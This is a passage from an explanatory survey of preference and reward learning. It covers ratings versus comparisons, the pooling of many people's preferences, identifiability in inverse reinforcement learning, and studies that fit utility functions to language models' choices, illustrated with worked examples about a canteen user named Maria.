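1/(1 + e^−0.5) − 1/(1 + e^0.5)

which is about 24 per cent. The chances of "better" and "much better" are about 26 and 12 per cent, and the rest of the time the rater calls the responses equal or prefers the other one. Training adjusts the boundaries between the grades along with the rewards.

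The researchers tested this with three language models, two sets of training data and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, so it often did better than fixed weights, but not reliably. It was much better than the alternatives at predicting how strongly people would prefer a response. On 448 new pairs, its prediction was within one grade of the right answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 50 per cent for the alternatives.

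The grades are ordinal data, and Afsharrad and colleagues recover the spacing between them by assuming that the noise is logistic and that the boundaries between grades are the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's argument casts doubt on the second assumption. If Maria calls both a correct dose and a livelier poem "much better", the reward model will learn that the two improvements matter about equally.

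One can also collect ratings but use only their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains simulated robots this way. People sort recordings of a robot's movements into classes such as bad, neutral and good, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The method picks one recording from each class, ranks them by predicted reward and compares their ranks with their classes. If the reward model ranks the neutral recording below the bad one, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is their mean, 2/3. Any reward model that orders the classes correctly has zero loss, however it spaces them.

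An earlier method required boundaries between the classes and pushed the predicted rewards in each class towards the middle of its band. The new method did better with ratings from eight people, who each used between 4 and 12 classes. This supports the invariance argument, since the order of people's ratings was useful even though they divided the scale very differently. But the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, so they didn't have to combine different people's scales.

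Kharyal and colleagues also compared their method with three that learn from comparisons between pairs, using simulated judgements without errors. In four of six tasks, robots trained with their method performed better at the end of training than those trained with any of the other three. Each method received the same number of judgements, although a person would have to watch two recordings to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. The experiment did not test what would happen if people made fewer errors when comparing than when rating.

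Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings and comparisons in one model. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, whose hidden score the model estimates along with the others. A like on a video, for example, counts as evidence that the video scores higher than the neutral item. Ratings and comparisons therefore both provide information about the same hidden scores.

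In one analysis, combining ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone for the same total effort, if the order of the best items matters most and people compare only those items. For example, a canteen with fifty dishes could ask Maria to rate them all and then compare every pair among her top ten. That takes 50 ratings and 45 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of dishes would take 1,225 comparisons. However, if a careless rating keeps a good dish out of the top ten, the comparisons can't correct the mistake.

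### One reward for many people

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one person's preferences, but reward models usually learn from many people's choices at once. Suppose 70 of 100 users slightly prefer brief answers and the other 30 strongly prefer detailed ones. Pooled choices may favour brief answers even if detailed ones would do more good overall. In voting theory, a method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility of the option the method picks. Distortion makes sense only if we can compare utilities between people.

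With two options and no errors, majority choice can have a distortion of about 3. Suppose each person's utilities for A and B add up to 1. Just over half of them slightly prefer A, with a utility of about 0.5 for each option. The rest have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. A wins with an average utility of about 0.25, although B would give about 0.75, three times as much. No fixed rule based only on people's choices does better, because an almost even split looks the same whichever side cares more.

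Random errors can reduce the loss, because people with weak preferences make more of them. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person who prefers an option by g chooses it with probability

σ(βg) = 1 / (1 + e^−βg)

where a larger β means more consistent choices. On average, this person adds σ(βg) − ½ to her side's lead. The curve flattens as g grows, so this amount is at most βg/4 and at least g·(σ(β) − ½). Let G_A be the sum of the gaps among people who prefer A, and G_B the sum among those who prefer B. If A wins the pooled choices, then

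βG_A/4 ≥ G_B·(σ(β) − ½)

and therefore

G_B / G_A ≤ β / (4σ(β) − 2)

Utility that people get equally from both options only brings the two averages closer together, so the same limit applies to the distortion. This limit is 1.08 when β is 1, about 5 when β is 10, and close to β/2 for larger values, so pooling can lose more when people choose more consistently.

In the example with 100 users, suppose β is 10, the 70 prefer brief answers by 0.1 and the 30 prefer detailed ones by 1. Brief answers then win 51 per cent of the choices, although the preferences for detailed answers add up to 30 and those for brief answers to only 7. If β were 1, choices would be less consistent and brief answers would win only 45 per cent. A reward model trained on the choices made when β is 10 would score brief answers slightly higher, and a chatbot that maximised this reward would give everyone brief answers.

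With more than two responses, the result can also depend on which ones people compared. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by number of wins, which gives the same order as adding up everyone's ranks. Removing a response that everyone ranks below the winner can therefore change which response comes first, as with the flats ranked on five attributes.

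Ratings or payments could prevent some of these losses, but only if the numbers are comparable between people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, so that someone with more money to spend doesn't dominate the results. This doesn't change what one rater's payments imply about that person's preferences, but when developers pool the payments, it gives a rater who hardly cares about any of the responses as much influence as one who cares a great deal.

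## Inferring a utility from observed choices

Developers and economists can also learn what people value by watching what they do instead of asking them. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, an observer infers what people prefer from what they buy, assuming that they choose rationally. If Maria buys curry from a menu of five lunches, an observer who knows the menu can infer that she ranks curry above the other four. Her choice therefore shows which lunch she prefers in four of the ten possible pairs.

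Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns to maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have used it to predict how vehicles will move and to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings. If a corridor on Maria's route to the canteen closed, someone who knew that she wanted lunch could find another way, while someone who had only copied her route would be stuck. Because the person is assumed to maximise the average total reward when outcomes are uncertain, the total is a gamble-based utility.

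### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of evidence about people's values as choices from different sets. Each option c stands for some behaviour with reward r(c), and a person chooses it with probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

where the sum covers every option in the set and a larger β means more reliable choices. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with more it is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model.

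| Evidence | Options the person chooses from | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours on show | Those behaviours |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | Those behaviours |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stopping or carrying on |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
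| State of a room | Every state the person could have left it in | The actions that lead to that state |

The fourth row is a rating with only two grades. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a comparison because, in experiments, people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Their framework has no entry for a 1-to-7 scale. To add one, we would have to say what each of the seven numbers means, and the range-frequency effect suggests that these meanings change with the set of items being rated.

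In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative evidence at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. One disadvantage of demonstrations is that the researcher has to guess what else the person could have done. This isn't necessary in a comparison, because the researcher picks both options.

### Options that only the observer sees

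*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows how a robot can infer the wrong preferences when it is mistaken about which options a person chose from. A shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with dull packaging and more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

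Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the shopper cares about value, and the dull packet is worth 2 units more to her, or she cares about packaging, and the flashy one is worth 2 units more. If β is 1, the robot expects her to buy the flashy packet 12 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. After she buys it once, the robot's probability that she cares about packaging rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second purchase increases the error by raising it to 98 per cent. A robot that knew she had seen only the flashy packet would have stayed at 50 per cent, because she would have bought it in either case.

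Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with routes across a grid, some of which crossed lava. They measured regret, the reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options. The median was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot usually did as well as it would have with the right set. The average regret was 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person had considered plus a better option, and 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the person had also considered options missing from the robot's set.

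In this last case, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the canteen has only soup and salad left, and Maria, who dislikes both, takes the soup. An observer who thinks she was choosing between soup, pizza and curry will conclude that soup is her favourite of the three.

Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes about the option set cancel out, giving zero average regret, if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. They suggest that robots assume a large set of options. That would help with the soup, since the observer would at least learn that the person preferred it to the salad, but not with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper hadn't seen.

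### What unlimited data leave open

An observer who knows all the options and watches forever may still be unable to identify the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so more of that data cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same decision in the task at hand.

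Suppose Maria walks from her office through a corridor to the canteen, where lunch is worth 10 to her. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so the trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose that entering the corridor is also worth 4.5, each step spent waiting there is worth −0.5, and leaving it is worth −5. The trip is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5), which is still 9. These added rewards cancel out on every route, so Maria would behave the same way under both reward functions.

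In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. In the example Φ is 5 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data. The reason, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, is that behaviour in any situation depends only on the differences between the available actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general situations and actions, including continuous ones. It also leaves open the rewards for anything the person has no chance of doing.

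The ambiguity can matter when the surroundings change. Suppose a robot has learned the second reward function and attached the 4.5 to going through the office door. If builders then make that door lead to a cupboard, the robot will send Maria into the cupboard instead of leaving her at her desk, because the penalty that used to cancel the 4.5 no longer applies.

One remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on where Maria is. This rules out the second reward function, which gives different rewards for staying in the office and going into the corridor, even though she starts in the office both times. The lecture note states what the surroundings must be like for this assumption to fix the reward up to an added constant. Another remedy is to watch her in several buildings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if actions lead to sufficiently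 different places in different environments, the learned reward will work in new environments even if it isn't fully identified.

Comparisons can also help. Maria could compare a clip that ends in the corridor with one in which she stays at her desk. The first reward function assigns 0 to both clips, while the second assigns 4.5 to the corridor clip, so her answer could distinguish the two functions. But she would have to judge only what happens in each clip and ignore how close it leaves her to the canteen.

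### Values and decision rules

These results assume that we know how Maria turns her values into choices, usually that she picks the best option apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour.

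Suppose Maria buys curry whenever it is on the menu. She may like curry best and choose what she likes best, like it least and choose what she likes least, or like all the lunches equally and buy curry out of habit. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so observing more of them wouldn't show which is right. In fact, any reward function fits her choices if we pair it with a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward.

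Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by picking the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. Any pair that fits has to reproduce Maria's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The habit explanation adds almost nothing to that program, so it is one of the simplest available. The second explanation is the first with the signs of the reward and the planner both reversed, so the two are about equally simple.

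A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify Maria's mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. They say that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a realistic explanation has to include judgements that the behaviour doesn't settle. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

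Watching Maria in more buildings doesn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in every building. Asking her whether she meant to buy curry doesn't settle it either, because her reply is also behaviour we have to interpret.

Still, people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that can't come from observation alone. Both sides in the dispute over ranking and rating make one of these assumptions. The invariance argument for ranking and Wang and Shah's theorem about scores each assume that a person's answers rise with what the items are worth to her, which excludes someone who always gives the highest score to what she likes least. The assumption is reasonable, but the answers can't confirm it.

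*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of someone whose behaviour changes as they learn, without assuming their choices are nearly optimal.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Once we accept some assumptions and fit a utility to choices, we can ask whether it explains anything beyond those choices. Testing this on one person is hard because people tire and remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer thousands of questions, starting afresh each time.

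In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They had 23 language models choose between two events at a time, typically asking each question ten times and showing the options in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each event has its own average utility and amount of noise.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. In larger models, fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge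 in language models as they grow.

Researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. But a signal can correlate with value without encoding it, an objection Hayden and Niv raise about value signals in the brain.

The most striking results were exchange rates between lives. For N lives in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U = a·ln(N) + b

If two countries have an a of 1 and the first country's b is 2.3 higher than the second's, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. These exchange rates are sensitive to the spacing of the utilities. With an a of 0.5, the same difference in b would imply a rate of 100 to 1.

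### Indifference or a favourite letter

Some models often answer "A" or "B" regardless of which option has that letter. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They think a model with no preference defaults to one letter because it has to answer something. They point out that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting the models' other choices. But removing a bias towards one letter should improve the fit whatever caused the bias.

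*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares such a model to a student who always marks the first option without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will record a perfectly balanced judgement. The researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options on all 18 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11. When the researchers changed how they accessed the models and let them reason first, both figures fell to 4. DeepSeek's average rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (evenly split choices) to 1 (completely one-sided choices).

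If choosing the same letter each time had meant indifference, the models' choices between the options should have stayed close to even. The models might have formed a preference only while reasoning, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the later answers reveal true values. But a 50–50 split is poor evidence of indifference unless the researcher also reports how often the model chose the same letter.

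### Choosing a prize and working for it

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between policies and between saving lives of different nationalities, religions and animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking if the entry won. Three AI judges compared pairs of entries without seeing which outcome each entry would fund.

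| Prompt | How often its entry beat the alternative |
|---|---|
| High-utility prize, against a low-utility prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so the 8,400 pairs showed no reliable effect of utility. The second row shows that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last row shows that a prize could also affect the models' work, although training against harmful requests may explain that effect.

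The fitted utilities therefore summarised the models' choices very well but didn't measure how hard the models would work for an outcome. The utilities may still predict other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found some agreement between the utilities and the models' open-ended choices, and Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals of requests.

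### A different order for each task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the utilities stay the same when a choice is part of a larger task. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, wording and labels, and when they added unrelated software records to the prompt. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

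In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, and they found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, showed a significant difference in 15 of its 60 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 of its 60. So a more capable model can be more coherent within one context and still change more between contexts.

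In another experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the order within categories often changed, and the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. When a is 1, a change of only about 0.9 in the difference between two utilities produces a shift of that size, since ln(2.47) is about 0.9.

A defender of stable utilities could reply that a model writing a Reddit post predicts what a Reddit user would choose, which needn't match its own preference. This is plausible for the video script, which the model writes in the user's voice. But the reply requires a way to tell which context shows the model's own preference, and a prompt without a task is just another context. The choices a model makes while writing news articles are better evidence of what it will do in that context than the choices it makes without a task.

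### One order or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single noisy utility doesn't fit language models' choices, even when the prompt stays the same. They had seven models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people to sacrifice in a road accident, city populations and the half-lives of atoms.

The researchers tested language models against a rule about how often one item beats another. If curry beats pizza 60 per cent of the time and pizza beats soup 70 per cent of the time, curry should beat soup at least 70 per cent of the time. Any choice model with one score per item and equal, independent noise satisfies this rule. In nearly all cases, the language models broke it more often than chance would explain, including when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

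Mazeika and colleagues' model lets some items be noisier than others, so it allows an item to beat a low-scoring rival less often than it beats a higher-scoring one. Suppose curry, pizza and soup have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their noise has standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Curry then beats pizza 92 per cent of the time and pizza beats soup 63 per cent, but curry beats soup only 74 per cent of the time. Such a pattern therefore doesn't by itself refute the model. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, and GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed one. It mostly chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

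Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several preference orders, each internally consistent. Cycles then arise as they do in elections where voters have different rankings. A statistical model with several orders often predicted new choices better than one with a single order. For the accident dilemmas, the effective number of orders ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

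The extra orders may not represent different values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 orders for city populations, which have only one correct order. It may have used different clues at different times, and other models may do the same when they compare people or jokes. The models in this study were also fairly small, so larger ones may need fewer orders.

### When models rate as well as choose

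In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 35 versions of language models both rate and choose between responses to the same 5,144 situations. The models rated each response separately with one of six phrases, and chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders. Only 17 versions gave enough usable answers. The median version among these chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Ratings and choices were positively related for all 17 versions, and for 10 of them the relation passed every reliability check across four sets of situations.

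Ratings therefore predicted choices, but with many exceptions. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options and safety.

Agreement also depends on whether a model has to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, by asking which of two values mattered more and by having the model resolve dilemmas in which values conflicted. With forced choices in both tasks, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the first task, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could give these answers in both tasks, many did so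 most of the time, and the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

The forced format had hidden how often the models would decline to choose. The rankings in the last condition came from the few choices the models still made, so the low correlations don't show that the models' preferences conflicted.

### From models to people

The limits on inferring a reward apply fully to people, since the proofs don't depend on who produces the behaviour. The results about forced choices probably apply to them in part, since people comparing flats also used a "cannot compare" option when offered one.

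The evidence for several orders is harder to apply to individual people. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human judgements of the accident dilemmas and found an effective number of 2.6 orders, but those judgements came from many people, who may each have had a single order. A researcher looking for several orders in one person would need that person to repeat the same comparisons many times without remembering earlier answers.

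Coherent choices by a language model don't show that people have coherent utilities. The model learned from text by millions of people, and a stable ranking could come from what they tend to write, even if few of them would rank the options that way.

Zhou and Ackerman's result about effort may not apply to people. A person who works for a prize can expect to receive it, whereas the models only read descriptions of prizes. People's ratings do predict some actions that require sacrifice, such as leaving a job, but that doesn't test whether a utility fitted to choices also predicts effort. A canteen could test this by fitting utilities to Maria's choices and then measuring how far she will walk for each lunch.
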